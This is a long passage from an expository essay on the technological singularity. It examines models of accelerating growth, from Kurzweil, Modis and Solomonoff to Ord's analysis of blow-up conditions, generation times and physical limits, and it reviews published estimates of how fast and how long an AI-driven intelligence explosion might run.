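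The lists may well share a bias towards recent events, which people remember in more detail. Suppose that important events have always happened at a constant rate, but that an event's chance of being listed is inversely proportional to its age. An event from 1,000 years ago is then ten times less likely to appear than one from 100 years ago, and the gaps between listed events are about ten times longer. This produces the same straight line even though nothing sped up. Real history did speed up in some respects, as population growth shows, so forgetting is unlikely to explain the whole line, but the chart cannot separate the two effects. The choice of events matters too, because the calculation depends on counting the World Wide Web as roughly equal in importance to the first cells.

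The line may also combine different histories. Korotayev (2024), in *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History*, finds that the growth of complexity in the universe at large slowed for a few billion years, which conflicts with the idea of one unbroken acceleration from the Milky Way to the transistor.

### Modis's logistic reading

Modis read his own data differently from Kurzweil. He fitted both an exponential and a logistic curve to the milestones and kept the logistic, citing the quality of the fit and "common sense". *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* explains that the ceiling in this model is all the complexity there is to discover. Modis concluded that complexity was already growing at its maximum rate and that change would soon begin to slow. Unlike Kurzweil's curve, the logistic has a midpoint that does not depend on the scale of the graph,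 and if it is the right curve, the fast period is roughly half over.

About twenty years later, Modis checked both forecasts in an update to *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*. The exponential fit had predicted milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, but he found none. The logistic fit predicted the next one for around 2033. The gaps between the exponential fit's milestones shrink from seven years to three, which suggests that the fit was exponential in the number of milestones rather than in years. If the gaps had kept shrinking in the same ratio, infinitely many milestones would have arrived by about 2020. The missing milestones are therefore evidence against growth closer to a hyperbola, and only weak evidence against steady exponential growth.

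The check also depends on who decides what counts as a milestone. Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, uses fourteen milestones since the domestication of fire and treats AI as the latest, comparable in importance to the internet. He expects the next around 2050 to 2052, and he expects complexity growth to peak about now and then decline. If AI already counts as a milestone, the exponential forecast was somewhat better than it appeared in the update, and the logistic forecast of 2033 was several years late.

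His logistic reading is worth considering because it gives the fast period an end, but the evidence for it is weak. Data from the rising half of an S-curve leave the ceiling very uncertain, and standard fitting methods tend to put it too low. Someone fitting such a curve partway through a long exponential might well find a peak just ahead.

### The complexity brake

In 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and Mark Greaves argued that science runs into a "complexity brake", a reason for growth to slow that does not depend on fitting curves. In a passage Kling quotes in *The Complexity Brake*, they say that the deeper scientists go into natural systems, the more specialised the knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. The brain is a prime example, because evolution has shaped each of its structures for its own task, whereas a computer has billions of identical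 transistors. In another extract, in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they say that the brain is getting harder to understand as people learn more about it.

AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* sets out Allen's argument that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware. To get the software, researchers would have to understand the brain in detail, find a way to duplicate brains, or build something equivalent from scratch. Allen thought a detailed understanding of the brain by 2045 would require science to accelerate massively, which he considered unlikely because of the complexity brake.

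Within about a week, Kurzweil (2011) complained in *Kurzweil responds* that Allen had cited only the 2001 essay and ignored the arguments in the book. One of those arguments, which he had already used against Kelly, is that the brain's design is far simpler than the brain itself. The design has to fit into the genome, which he says contains only 30 to 100 million bytes once compressed. The rest of the brain's complexity comes from repetition, chance and experience.

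The size of the genome suggests that the brain's design is not endlessly complicated. It is much weaker evidence that the design is easy to work out, since a short set of instructions can be very hard to understand without knowing how cells carry them out. Both men also strongly emphasized understanding the brain. But the large neural networks behind the recent progress in AI came mostly from training on data, which is closer to Allen's third route, building from scratch. The brake on brain science therefore held back AI less than Allen expected, although other kinds of research may have their own brakes.

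We can modify Kurzweil's equation so that each addition to knowledge becomes harder as knowledge grows. The equation becomes dW/dt = a·e^(kt)·W^p, where k is the growth rate of spending and p is below 1. Knowledge eventually grows exponentially at the rate k/(1 − p). If spending grows by 5 per cent a year and p is ½, knowledge grows by about 10 per cent a year and its doubling time stops shrinking. This change ends the acceleration, but knowledge keeps growing exponentially for as long as spending does. If spending levelled off, each doubling of knowledge would take longer than the one before.

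A stronger brake could stop growth altogether. In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, Naam supposes that the difficulty of designing an intelligence rises with the square of its level. A machine twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design a successor 40 per cent more intelligent than itself. The next gain would be 19 per cent, and all the gains together would only double the first machine's intelligence.

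### Choosing a threshold

The best way to repair Kurzweil's definition is to state a threshold growth rate. In a comment under Felten's post, Paul Christiano points out that growth has not always been steadily exponential. The world's population once grew by about 0.001 per cent a year, then by 0.01, 0.1 and 1 per cent. He asks whether there is still room for growth of 10 or 100 per cent a year, and thinks that most people would call a very large increase a singularity. At 10 per cent a year, the economy doubles about every seven years, and at 100 per cent it doubles every year. With either figure as the threshold, people could check when a fast period started and ended, and the dates would not depend on how the graph was drawn.

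A threshold can be a level or a speed. Kurzweil's "transformative levels" are the first kind, such as enough computing power to match a human brain. The exact level matters little if growth is fast. If the quantity doubles every year, it takes only about three more years to reach a level ten times higher. But a quantity that keeps growing stays above any level it has passed, so a level can mark the start of a period but not its end.

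A threshold for the speed of change can mark both the start and the end of a period, but the start date depends heavily on the threshold chosen. In Kurzweil's fitted formula, the doubling time of computing power per dollar falls below two years in 1959, below one year in 2015, below six months in 2072 and below one month in 2218. Each halving of the threshold moves the start 57 years later. The doubling time never rises, so none of these periods has an end. A speed threshold can't mark a start or an end on a plain exponential, because the doubling time is constant.

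A threshold is least arbitrary if growth changes in jumps. Sandberg reports that Hanson found the history of the world economy fits three modes of growth, with doubling times of 224,000, 909 and 6.3 years, and fairly rapid shifts between them. Any doubling-time threshold between, say, 500 and 20 years would mark roughly the same shift into the industrial era. Another jump of similar size would bring the doubling time down to a few weeks or less, and a threshold of one year would mark it about as well as one of three months. If growth speeds up smoothly, there is no gap between doubling times in which to put the threshold.

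Even then, one must choose what to measure, since computing power, knowledge and the economy could reach their growth thresholds decades apart. One must also choose an area, since several countries have grown by around 10 per cent a year for long stretches while catching up with richer ones, but the world as a whole has not. Growth also fluctuates, so a single boom year might count as a fast period in annual figures and disappear in a ten-year average. Such an average, however, cannot date a start or an end to within a year. Vinge seems to have expected such difficulties. In 2005 he listed Kurzweil's book under "soft takeoffs", transitions that take years, perhaps with "the exact beginning and end points a matter of debate".

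## The argument that machines designing faster machines run away in finite time

A smooth exponential has no special point, but one well-known argument about machines does lead to a definite date. It takes Moore's law as it stood under human engineers and asks what would happen if computers took over the engineering:

1. While human researchers design computers at a steady pace, computer speed doubles every two years.
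2. At some point computers take over all of the design work. At first they do it exactly as fast as the people did.
3. The computers work at a rate proportional to the speed of their hardware, so each doubling of speed also doubles the rate of design.
4. Every doubling requires the same amount of design work, and nothing else holds it up.
5. The first doubling therefore takes 2 years, the second 1 year, the third 6 months, the fourth 3 months, and so on.
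6. These intervals add up to 4 years. Infinitely many doublings fit in before then, so computer speed passes every finite value by the end of the fourth year.

This follows the hyperbola tabulated earlier, in which each doubling takes half the remaining time, so nearly all the growth comes at the end. Computers become a thousand times faster about a day and a half before the four years are up, and a million times faster two minutes before.

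The idea goes back at least to Ray Solomonoff, a physicist by training who worked on machine learning. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), he started from the cost of computing halving every four years, and noted that the halving time would itself halve once there were as many artificial computer scientists as human ones. Yudkowsky opens *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5* (2001; first version 1996) by asking what happens to a two-year doubling time "when computer-based AIs are doing the research".

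### What the premises assume

The second premise requires computers to do the research, not just help with it. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky imagines giving Intel's engineers much faster computers. He guesses that the doubling time would fall from eighteen months to about seventeen, because computing power is not the main limit on their work. A runaway requires the slowest part of the process to speed up, and in chip design that part has been human thought.

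If the researchers themselves run on computers, an unchanged Moore's law is hard to defend. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, recalls asking Kurzweil why his chart continued the usual trend past the point where a cheap computer has a billion times the power of a human brain. Kurzweil replied that superintelligent machines would keep the trend going. But the doubling time would stay the same only if the problems got harder at exactly the rate the researchers got faster, and Yudkowsky sees no reason to expect that.

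He does not trust the series as a forecast either. If the first doubling takes 18 months, the next two take 9 and 4.5 months, and so on, so speed would become infinite after 36 months. He concludes only that progress would run well ahead of the old Moore's law. He thinks that if difficulty rose steeply enough to prevent this, human engineers should also have progressed much more slowly than they did.

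That last argument would be stronger if the number of engineers had stayed constant. Intel has put exponentially more research hours into successive chips, as Yudkowsky himself points out, so some of the past progress came from extra people, which weakens the fourth premise. The programmer Hal Finney, who had posted similar mathematics, raised other objections in a 1999 mailing-list thread, "Re: Hans Moravec". He argued that returns would diminish and that growing numbers of computers and people would be harder to coordinate.

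The effect of diminishing returns depends on how steep they are. Suppose each doubling of speed needs 50% more work than the one before. The intervals are then 2 years, 18 months, 13.5 months and so on, and add up to 8 years instead of 4. If each doubling needs twice as much work as the last, every doubling takes 2 years, and the machines only continue Moore's law. If the work more than doubles each time, progress slows down. Yudkowsky says that chip performance has doubled faster than Intel's investment has. This suggests that the work needed for each doubling has less than doubled, which would lead to a runaway, but only if past trends continue and design work is the only bottleneck.

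### Solomonoff's equations

Solomonoff turned the idea into a model with two equations. As Sandberg states it, C is the size of the computer science community, counting both people and machines, and x is the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. R is the rate of spending on artificial researchers, in units such that R = 1 buys the equivalent of the whole human community every year at the starting price. Then

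C′ = R·x and (log x)′ = A·C.

The first equation describes buying researchers. The second makes the price of computing fall at a rate proportional to the number of researchers. The constant A is (log 2)/4, or about 0.173, so x doubles every four years as long as C stays at 1.

To combine the two, differentiate the first. This gives C″ = R·x′ = R·x·A·C = A·C·C′, which is the derivative of A·C²/2. So C′ equals A·C²/2 plus a constant, and the starting values fix the constant:

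C′ = A(C² − 1)/2 + R.

For large C this is essentially the equation of the hyperbola, and C goes to infinity at a finite date for any positive R. The time this takes is the integral of 1/C′ from C = 1 to infinity. The exact times are slightly shorter than those Solomonoff printed and Sandberg repeated.

| Spending, R | Years to infinity, exact | Years to infinity, as printed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 4.62 |
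| 0.1 | 11.0 | 11.11 |
| 0.01 | 21.4 | 21.51 |

The difference is harmless, and a numerical solution in small steps would lag in this way. The date of infinity depends little on the budget. Cutting spending a hundredfold delays it by only about 17 years, because cheaper computing soon makes up for the smaller budget.

Solomonoff took R = 0.1 as his main case. He estimated that hardware with the power of a human brain cost ten million dollars in 1985, and assumed that ten thousand such machines would match the computer science community. Those machines would have cost 100 billion dollars in 1985 and would cost 100 million forty years later. Spending ten million dollars a year from that point would give R = 0.1. In an afterthought, he said that his price per machine might be too low by a factor of 3 to 10, and the number of machines too high by at least as much, since the parts of one large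 machine can cooperate far better than separate people.

| Size of community, C | Time left before infinity | Halving time of the price of computing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.0 years | 4 years |
| 2 | 5.7 years | 2 years |
| 10 | 14 months | 5 months |
| 100 | 6 weeks | 2 weeks |
| 1,000 | 4 days | 1.5 days |

The last column shows roughly where the model stops being believable. A price that halves every two weeks requires a new generation of hardware at least that often, unless each generation is a very large improvement, and the equations include no time for building anything. Solomonoff knew that such infinities usually mark the point where equations break down. He thought the assumption most likely to fail was the steady exponential fall in the price of computing, which had depended on one new technology after another. He called infinity "a bit high" and settled for a growth factor of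 at least 100 within the eleven years.

### Moravec's version

Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, used knowledge, W, in place of spending, with computer speed V = e^W. Unaided people add to knowledge at a constant rate, which gives the ordinary Moore's law described earlier. If computers alone produce the knowledge, at a rate proportional to their speed, then dW/dt = e^W. The solution is V = −1/t, a hyperbola that goes to infinity as t rises to 0. Moravec also modelled people and computers working together, with dW/dt = 1 + e^W. This curve follows Moore's law for a long time, then bends upwards and goes to infinity.

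If speed doubles every two years under human engineers, the three versions take different times to reach infinite speed. The halving series takes 4 years from the moment when computers take over at human speed. Moravec's computers-only equation takes 2.9 years, because each small gain in speed helps at once, whereas the researchers in the series speed up only after each full doubling. If people keep working alongside the computers, it takes 2 years from the moment when the computers contribute as much as the people. Whether improvements feed back continuously or in steps changes the time only modestly here, but it matters a great deal for whether infinite speed is possible at all.

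### Why a date for infinity is not a length

All these models reach infinity after a finite time, such as four years or eleven. The formula can't hold beyond that time, but the length of the singularity also depends on what happens after the formula fails.

If change counts as fast whenever the community is on course to double within a year, the fast period in Solomonoff's main case starts in year 9. Suppose the price of computing then stops falling permanently when the community reaches a hundred times its original size, six weeks before the date on which the formula gives infinity. Continued spending still makes the community grow, but by the same amount each year, so each doubling takes longer than the last. About eleven months after the price stops falling, the community is no longer on course to double within a year. The fast period therefore lasts about 2.8 years and ends after the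 date given for infinity.

If the price instead keeps halving every two weeks, the fast period in the model never ends. The equations are the same in both cases up to the break, so we cannot use them to predict which will happen.

### The exponent in economic models

Economists usually write the feedback as dA/dt = kA^r, where A now stands for the capability of AI systems and k is a constant. This is the growth law introduced earlier, with k and r replacing g and p. Each doubling of A adds twice as much as the one before, at 2^r times the speed, so it takes 2^(1 − r) times as long. When r is above 1, the doubling times shrink by a constant ratio, so their sum is finite. If the first doubling takes 2 years, the sum is 4 years for r = 2, nearly 7 years for r = 1.5 and about 30 years for r = 1.1.

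The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains how recent models of AI research arrive at an r above 1. They start from a growth model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1 − β).

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for researchers duplicating one another's work, while β is positive and allows for ideas becoming harder to find. Because β is positive, a constant number of researchers can't sustain even exponential growth.

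The argument for a singularity treats A as the efficiency of AI software. On fixed hardware, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many artificial researchers, so L is proportional to A. Putting this into the equation gives A the exponent 1 + λ − β, which is above 1 whenever λ is greater than β.

We can roughly estimate from past growth whether λ is greater than β. If technology and research effort both grew at steady exponential rates, the equation implies that λ/β equals the growth rate of technology divided by that of research effort. For example, if software efficiency had doubled every year while research effort doubled every two years, λ would be twice β. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, compare these rates and find that AI software has probably improved faster than the effort behind it has grown. In their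 model, this is enough for progress to accelerate once AI does the research.

This is better evidence than Solomonoff had, but it concerns a narrower claim. Ord points out that such a model describes an explosion in efficiency or in the amount of labour, in which the number of researchers grows but their intelligence does not. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent. The estimate also describes research by people, and λ or β might change once machines do the work.

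### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

With a power law, anything faster than an exponential goes to infinity at a finite date. Ord shows that this comes from the choice of formula. He replaces kA^r with an unspecified function f(A), so that dA/dt = f(A). The time needed to climb from a starting level A₀ past every finite level is then

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), taken from A₀ to infinity.

As long as f(A) is positive at every level along the way, a singularity occurs exactly when this integral is finite. Ord calls this the *blow-up condition*. If f falls to zero at some level, growth stops there.

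Growth is faster than exponential whenever f grows more than proportionally with A, which is a weaker condition than the one for blow-up. Ord's example is f(A) = A·log A. The percentage growth rate keeps rising, but the integral is infinite, and A grows as a double exponential without becoming infinite in finite time. Kurzweil had preferred the same formula. Ord thinks it could arise if A is the number of artificial researchers and each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of their number, because they benefit a little from one another's work.

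A series of doublings shows the difference. Suppose the nth doubling takes 2/n years, so the intervals are 2 years, 1 year, 8 months, 6 months and so on. The first two are the same as in the halving series, but the sum of these intervals grows without limit. There are 82 doublings in the first ten years and more than 12,000 in the first twenty, yet the quantity is finite on every date. Growth under A·log A follows roughly this pattern. If the nth doubling took 2/n² years, the intervals would sum to about 3.3 years, and there would be a singularity.

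So the boundary lies a little above A·log A. Ord finds a family of formulas just below it, such as A·log A·log(log A), that produce triple-exponential growth or faster. He admits that these formulas occupy a narrow range and that modest diminishing returns would push growth out of it. If feedback were really continuous, he would consider them little more than a curiosity.

### Feedback loops that take time

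Real feedback happens in discrete cycles, because an AI system has to design, train and test its successor before the successor can do any research. Ord calls the length of one cycle the *generation time*.

If each round adds A² to A, starting from 1, the continuous version reaches infinity after one year. If each round instead takes a year, A goes 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806, 3,263,442. A is still finite after any number of years, because there have been only finitely many rounds and each has added a finite amount. This holds whatever rule sets the size of the improvements. A can reach infinity by a finite date only if infinitely many rounds come before that date, so the rounds must become shorter without limit.

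Ord turns this into a theorem. Let Tₙ be the length of the nth round. When capability grows in such rounds, there is a singularity if and only if two conditions hold:

- The generation times T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … have a finite sum. Ord names this the Zeno condition, after the ancient puzzle about completing infinitely many steps.
- The improvements have an infinite sum, so that capability has no ceiling.

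If both conditions hold, infinitely many rounds finish by a finite date, and capability passes every finite level by then. If the first condition fails, only finitely many rounds happen by any given date. If the second fails, capability stays below some finite level even after infinitely many rounds.

Neither condition can make up for a failure of the other. In one of Ord's examples, the nth round takes 1/n of a year and multiplies A by 2^A. Starting from 1, A grows to a number of about 620 digits after four rounds, which take just over two years. But there is never a singularity, because 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … has no finite sum. In another example, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 of a year and adds only 1/n to A. Both conditions hold, and A becomes infinite after about a hundred years. But after a billion rounds, which take about nineteen years, A has risen by only about 21. The first example would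 surely seem more explosive to anyone living through both. Whether a curve has a mathematical singularity is therefore a poor guide to how dramatic the change would be or when it would come.

A minimum generation time rules out a singularity, because only finitely many generations can then fit into any finite period. Suppose no doubling in the halving series can take less than a week. The first seven doublings are unaffected, but the eighth would have taken less than that, so from then on speed doubles once a week. At the end of year 4, when the original argument gives infinite speed, computers are 256 times as fast as at the start.

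Ord thinks generation times are highly unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. Finding a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technique might take decades, and improving the main training of a model takes months. An AI system can take just seconds to redesign the software around a model, but that software is only a small part of what makes the system good at research, and Ord expects the gains from redesigning it to run out if nothing else changes.

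The theorem holds, but it isn't enough to estimate how fast things could get. A floor of one second and a floor of one year both prevent infinity, but the decade that followed would be very different in each case. An estimate requires the actual floor, and Ord gives no figure for it.

Doubling times cannot replace generation times in this argument. In the example where each yearly round adds A², the average doubling time falls from a year in the first round to about a month in the fifth, and it keeps falling towards zero. But each generation still takes a year, so A remains finite after any finite number of years. Even equal additions would make A infinite in finite time if the rounds shortened quickly enough for infinitely many to fit. The continuous equations obscure this difference because they have no separate quantity for the length of a round.

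### Singularities that depend on the measure

The theorem refers to "capability", which has no agreed unit, so the same progress can correctly be described as linear or exponential. Chess programs, for example, have improved roughly linearly on the usual rating scale, but that scale is the logarithm of a more basic measure of playing strength, on which they have improved exponentially.

Taking the logarithm of a quantity can turn faster-than-exponential growth into slower growth, but it cannot remove a singularity. If the quantity passes every finite level by a certain date, so does its logarithm. Ord finds this reassuring because we can test for a singularity without first choosing whether to measure the quantity or its logarithm.

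Other changes of measure do create or remove an infinity. Suppose an AI system makes mistakes on 10 per cent of its tasks, and the error rate falls by one percentage point a year. Its accuracy rises in a straight line from 90 per cent to 100 per cent in year 10. The average number of tasks per mistake after t years is 100/(10 − t), a hyperbola that goes to infinity in year 10. This infinity means only that the system has stopped making mistakes on tasks of this kind.

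Ord calls this a *coordinate singularity*, the physicists' name for an infinity that comes from the way they measure something. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 formula for a black hole had an infinity at the edge of the hole, and physicists took decades to establish that his coordinates produced it. The infinity at the centre remains in any coordinates.

He gives the same warning about a popular measure of AI progress, the time horizon published by the research organisation METR. This measure is based on how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that an AI system can complete with a given reliability. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on tasks of any length, provided they were of the kind tested. The system might still be poor at learning new skills or at creative work, and other systems might be far more capable. Even unlimited computing efficiency might leave an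 AI system weak in fields with no clear way to check its answers.

So some measure can go to infinity on a real date even if nothing physical becomes infinite. Ord is unsure what to make of this, but it means that anyone forecasting a singularity has to name the measure they are using, and that reaching the predicted date may not be evidence of runaway intelligence.

### Four phases and a plateau

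Ord goes on to describe what might happen instead of a singularity. If each round multiplies capability by a fixed factor and generation times have a floor, he expects four phases:

1. People do the research, and capability grows exponentially at the pace they can manage.
2. AI systems take over more and more of the work. Generation times fall towards machine speed, the growth rate climbs, and growth is faster than exponential.
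3. Generation times reach their floor. Growth is exponential again, but with a much shorter doubling time.
4. Capability nears a ceiling, and the curve bends over and levels off, as a logistic does.

This account describes what comes afterwards, which the halving series does not, and it gives the fast period an end. The acceleration ends with the second phase, when the doubling time stops falling. Change is then at its fastest in percentage terms, and it stays fast through the whole third phase. The length of the explosion therefore depends on whether one counts only the acceleration or the whole period of fast change.

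In the halving series with a one-week floor, doublings begin to take less than a year at the end of year 3. If the fast period starts then, doublings keep getting shorter for almost another year, until they reach the floor. If the ceiling is a billion times the starting speed, getting near it takes 23 more weekly doublings, and the fast period lasts about 17 months in all. A ceiling of a billion billion times the starting speed would add about 30 weeks. In both cases the fast period ends after year 4, the date of the infinity, so that date is not an upper limit on when it ends.

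The plateau doesn't have to be near the limits of intelligence. Ord lists several ceilings that growth might meet first, including the best that silicon chips or neural networks can do, a lack of suitable training data, and flaws in the AI system that started the process. A limit on the speed of growth would end the acceleration without causing a plateau. If A could only rise by a certain amount each year, the curve would settle into a straight line, and a maximum percentage rate would leave it exponential.

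The four phases are a plausible sketch rather than a prediction. They depend on improvements staying proportional from one round to the next until the ceiling takes effect. If the improvements shrank earlier, growth might level off before generation times reached their floor, and there would be no exponential third phase. Ord's paper also does not estimate how long any phase would take.

### What measurements could show

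Ord's analysis suggests that measurements of progress cannot show which of these curves the world is following. The blow-up condition and the Zeno condition both concern growth all the way to infinity, while any record covers only a finite part of it. Growth that has been slow so far could turn into a singularity if f rises steeply later, and very fast growth could flatten out.

Suppose that some measure of AI capability grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the third. If the growth rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, capability follows a curve of the form e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which is finite on every date. Someone who assumed the usual power law might instead conclude from the same three months that growth is hyperbolic, and calculate a date on which capability becomes infinite.

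Ord accepts that an estimated r above 1 is evidence for an explosion and an r below 1 is evidence against one, but he thinks this evidence is limited. It is even weaker when r is close to 1, because very small differences then decide the outcome and measures of intelligence are rough. The comparison between software progress and research effort is limited too. It may show that progress would accelerate over the range for which there are data, but it doesn't show how far the acceleration would go.

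Change could still be fast without a singularity. If AI made research ten times as fast and did nothing else, the world would make ten years of progress every year, but the curve of progress would keep the same shape. Such a period would have a clear start, and it would end when the speed-up stopped or there was nothing left to discover.

Ord suggests that the leading AI companies might have to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training. These figures would be more informative about the approach to a singularity than another benchmark score, because they would show whether generation times were still falling. If they had stopped falling for good, the acceleration would be over. The figures would not show how far away the ceiling was, or how much longer the fast growth would therefore continue.

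## What would stop the acceleration, and how long it could last

The length of the fast period depends on how many doublings remain before growth reaches a ceiling and how long each takes. Nobody knows either number, but simple arithmetic shows when the ceiling makes much difference.

### Counting the doublings

Effective computing power is the amount of computing available to AI multiplied by the efficiency of the software that runs on it. If it can grow ten billion times (ten orders of magnitude) before it reaches a ceiling, it can double about 33 times. At a steady 3 months each, those doublings would take a little over 8 years. If the first takes 3 months and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, all 33 would take about 2.4 years. If doublings shorten in this way but can never take less than a month, the total would be about 3.5 years, with the first eleven taking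 about 21 months and the other 22 taking a month each.

The table gives the years needed to reach a nearer and a more distant ceiling as well. The first doubling always takes 3 months.

| Each later doubling takes | 5 orders of magnitude (17 doublings) | 10 orders (33 doublings) | 20 orders (66 doublings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | 2.1 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| 10% less, but never under a month | 2.2 | 3.5 | 6.3 |
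| 3 months | 4.3 | 8.3 | 16.5 |
| 10% more time than the last | 10 | 56 | 1,346 |

In the top row, the ceiling barely affects the length, because any number of doublings would fit into 2.5 years. Once there is a floor, each further order of magnitude adds more than three months, so an error in the ceiling also makes the estimated length wrong.

Most of the years in the bottom row are slow ones, and these account for its sensitivity to the ceiling. Doublings start to take more than a year after about 8 years, when computing power has grown 33,000-fold. If we count only the years before that point as fast, the fast period lasts about 8 years under all three ceilings.

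These calculations also assume that growth continues at full speed until it reaches the ceiling. If growth followed a logistic curve, the quantity would reach only half its ceiling after 33 doubling times, and would take about three more to reach 90 per cent.

### Limits set by physics

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least kT·ln 2 of heat, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A leading AI chip of the mid-2020s does about 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second on 700 watts, so each operation uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules. If each operation has to erase 1,000 bits, chips could become at most about 250,000 times more efficient, which is about 18 doublings. A computer that never erased anything could do better, but nobody has built one that competes with ordinary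 chips.

The supply of energy allows more growth. Starting from one gigawatt, the output of a large power station, power use would have to double 27 times to equal all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and 58 times to equal the whole output of the Sun. Waste heat would cause trouble on Earth sooner, because after about 20 doublings it would warm the planet a little over half as strongly as a doubling of carbon dioxide does.

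Other limits are much further away. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), Seth Lloyd calculated that one kilogram of matter can perform at most about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. That is some 35 orders of magnitude faster than the chip, or nearly 120 doublings. Lloyd's "ultimate laptop" would reach this speed by using its entire mass as energy, at a temperature of hundreds of millions of degrees, so it is a poor guide to what engineers could build.

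In *Universal Limits on Computation* (2004), Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman derived a limit from the accelerating expansion of the universe, which puts most matter permanently out of reach. They concluded that any civilisation could process at most about 10¹²⁰ bits, and so Moore's law could last no more than about 600 years. The number of years depends on the speed of growth. At one doubling every 18 months, 600 years contain 400 doublings, which multiply a quantity by about 10¹²⁰. At one doubling a month, 400 doublings would take only about 33 years.

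The speed of light limits how fast a civilisation can reach new resources. If it expands in all directions at a constant speed, the volume it controls grows with the cube of time. Each doubling of that volume takes 26 per cent of the time already spent expanding, so a doubling that starts after a century takes 26 years, and one that starts after ten thousand years takes 2,600. Ord calls this growth "slow and cubic" and puts the number of stars in our galaxy at 200 billion. Going from one star to all of them takes about 37 doublings. The far side of the galaxy is some 75,000 light years away, so those doublings would take at least 2,000 years each on average. A burst of growth therefore could not continue at anything like its initial speed beyond the solar system.

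Of these limits, only chip efficiency, power and heat could matter within the first few decades, and the speed of construction would probably matter before any of them. If the power supply doubled every three months, it would grow from one gigawatt to a million gigawatts in five years, several hundred times as much electricity as the world now generates. Fast growth that lasted more than a few years would therefore have to come mainly from something that needs less construction.

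### Estimates for a burst driven by software

Many of the published estimates deal with software, because it can improve without new power stations. In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) distinguish an explosion in AI software alone from one that also includes better chip technology, and from a "full-stack" explosion that includes chip production as well. They think the broader explosions might start more gradually but could eventually become very fast, even if the software explosion never happened or soon levelled off. If it did level off, there could be two fast periods with a lull between them.

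According to a summary of their paper, each feedback loop could increase effective computing power by 20 to 30 orders of magnitude before reaching physical limits. For chip technology alone, that range is hard to reconcile with Landauer's limit, which leaves room for between five and six orders of magnitude on the assumption above. Using all the Sun's power as well would bring the total to about 23, so the range is more believable for the loops combined.

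In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden (2025) ran many simulations of a software explosion, assuming that AI had taken over the research. They varied the initial speed-up, the returns to further research and the distance to the limits of software. They put the chance of more than three years of AI progress in less than one year at about 60 per cent, and the chance of more than ten years at about 20 per cent.

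The distance to the limits is the least certain of these inputs. One author said in the online discussion of the work that he had interviewed people about how far software could surpass the brain's efficiency, then asked others to review their guesses. He agreed with a critic that the true uncertainty was "way bigger" than the simulation allowed, and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely. If each doubling takes some minimum time, a wider range for the limits also means a wider range for how long the acceleration could last.

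In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse look at technology as a whole. Human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, and they estimate that AI systems' total cognitive work is growing more than 500 times faster than people's. Once the two are of similar size, total research effort would grow much faster. Allowing for diminishing returns, they think this could produce a century's worth of technological progress in a decade. The decade expresses the speed of progress and isn't based on any limit to it, so their estimate is compatible with a fast period of ten years or fifty.

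Forecasters have been more doubtful about a speed-up in the near future. In a pilot study that METR published in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that effective computing power would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters, who have unusually good records of prediction, gave a median of 8 per cent.

### Running out of ideas

All these bursts could end long before they reached a ceiling if each improvement became harder to find. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish are caught first. For example, US regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. He thinks artificial researchers would face the same problem because the difficulty comes from the problems left to solve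 rather than from the researchers.

Thorstad also cites Moore's law, which continued from 1971 to 2014 only because chip companies put in vastly more labour and money as the productivity of their research fell eighteenfold. This decline is weaker evidence that an explosion would die out than it looks, because chips went through about 21 doublings in those years, so each doubling took only about 14 per cent more work than the last.

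The argument that gives a total of four years assumes that computers do the research and work twice as fast after each doubling. If each doubling required 14 per cent more work than the last, it would take 57 per cent as long, and the total would rise to about 4.7 years. The diminishing returns in Thorstad's chip example would therefore barely slow the acceleration. Drug research may differ, because nothing there has improved a millionfold to offset the rising cost.

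Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks is more serious. If nine-tenths of a process can become faster without limit and the rest can't speed up at all, the whole process can become only ten times faster. He concludes that a single bottleneck would be enough to halt an explosion, but such a bottleneck only sets a minimum doubling time. If a doubling takes people 3 months, the minimum is 9 days, and 33 doublings at that rate take about ten months. To end growth, the part that resists improvement would have to take longer and longer for each doubling, or limit the final result.

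*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows how a limit on the final result could produce what the paper calls a growth spurt. Suppose that training an AI system involves two processes, each using half of the computing, and that AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process came to need no computing at all, training would still use half as much as before. Training efficiency would double and then stop rising unless AI learned to improve the other process too. Some parts of the work may also be near their own limits. If the low-level programs that run calculations on a chip already achieve half of the chip's maximum performance, they can improve by at most a factor of two.

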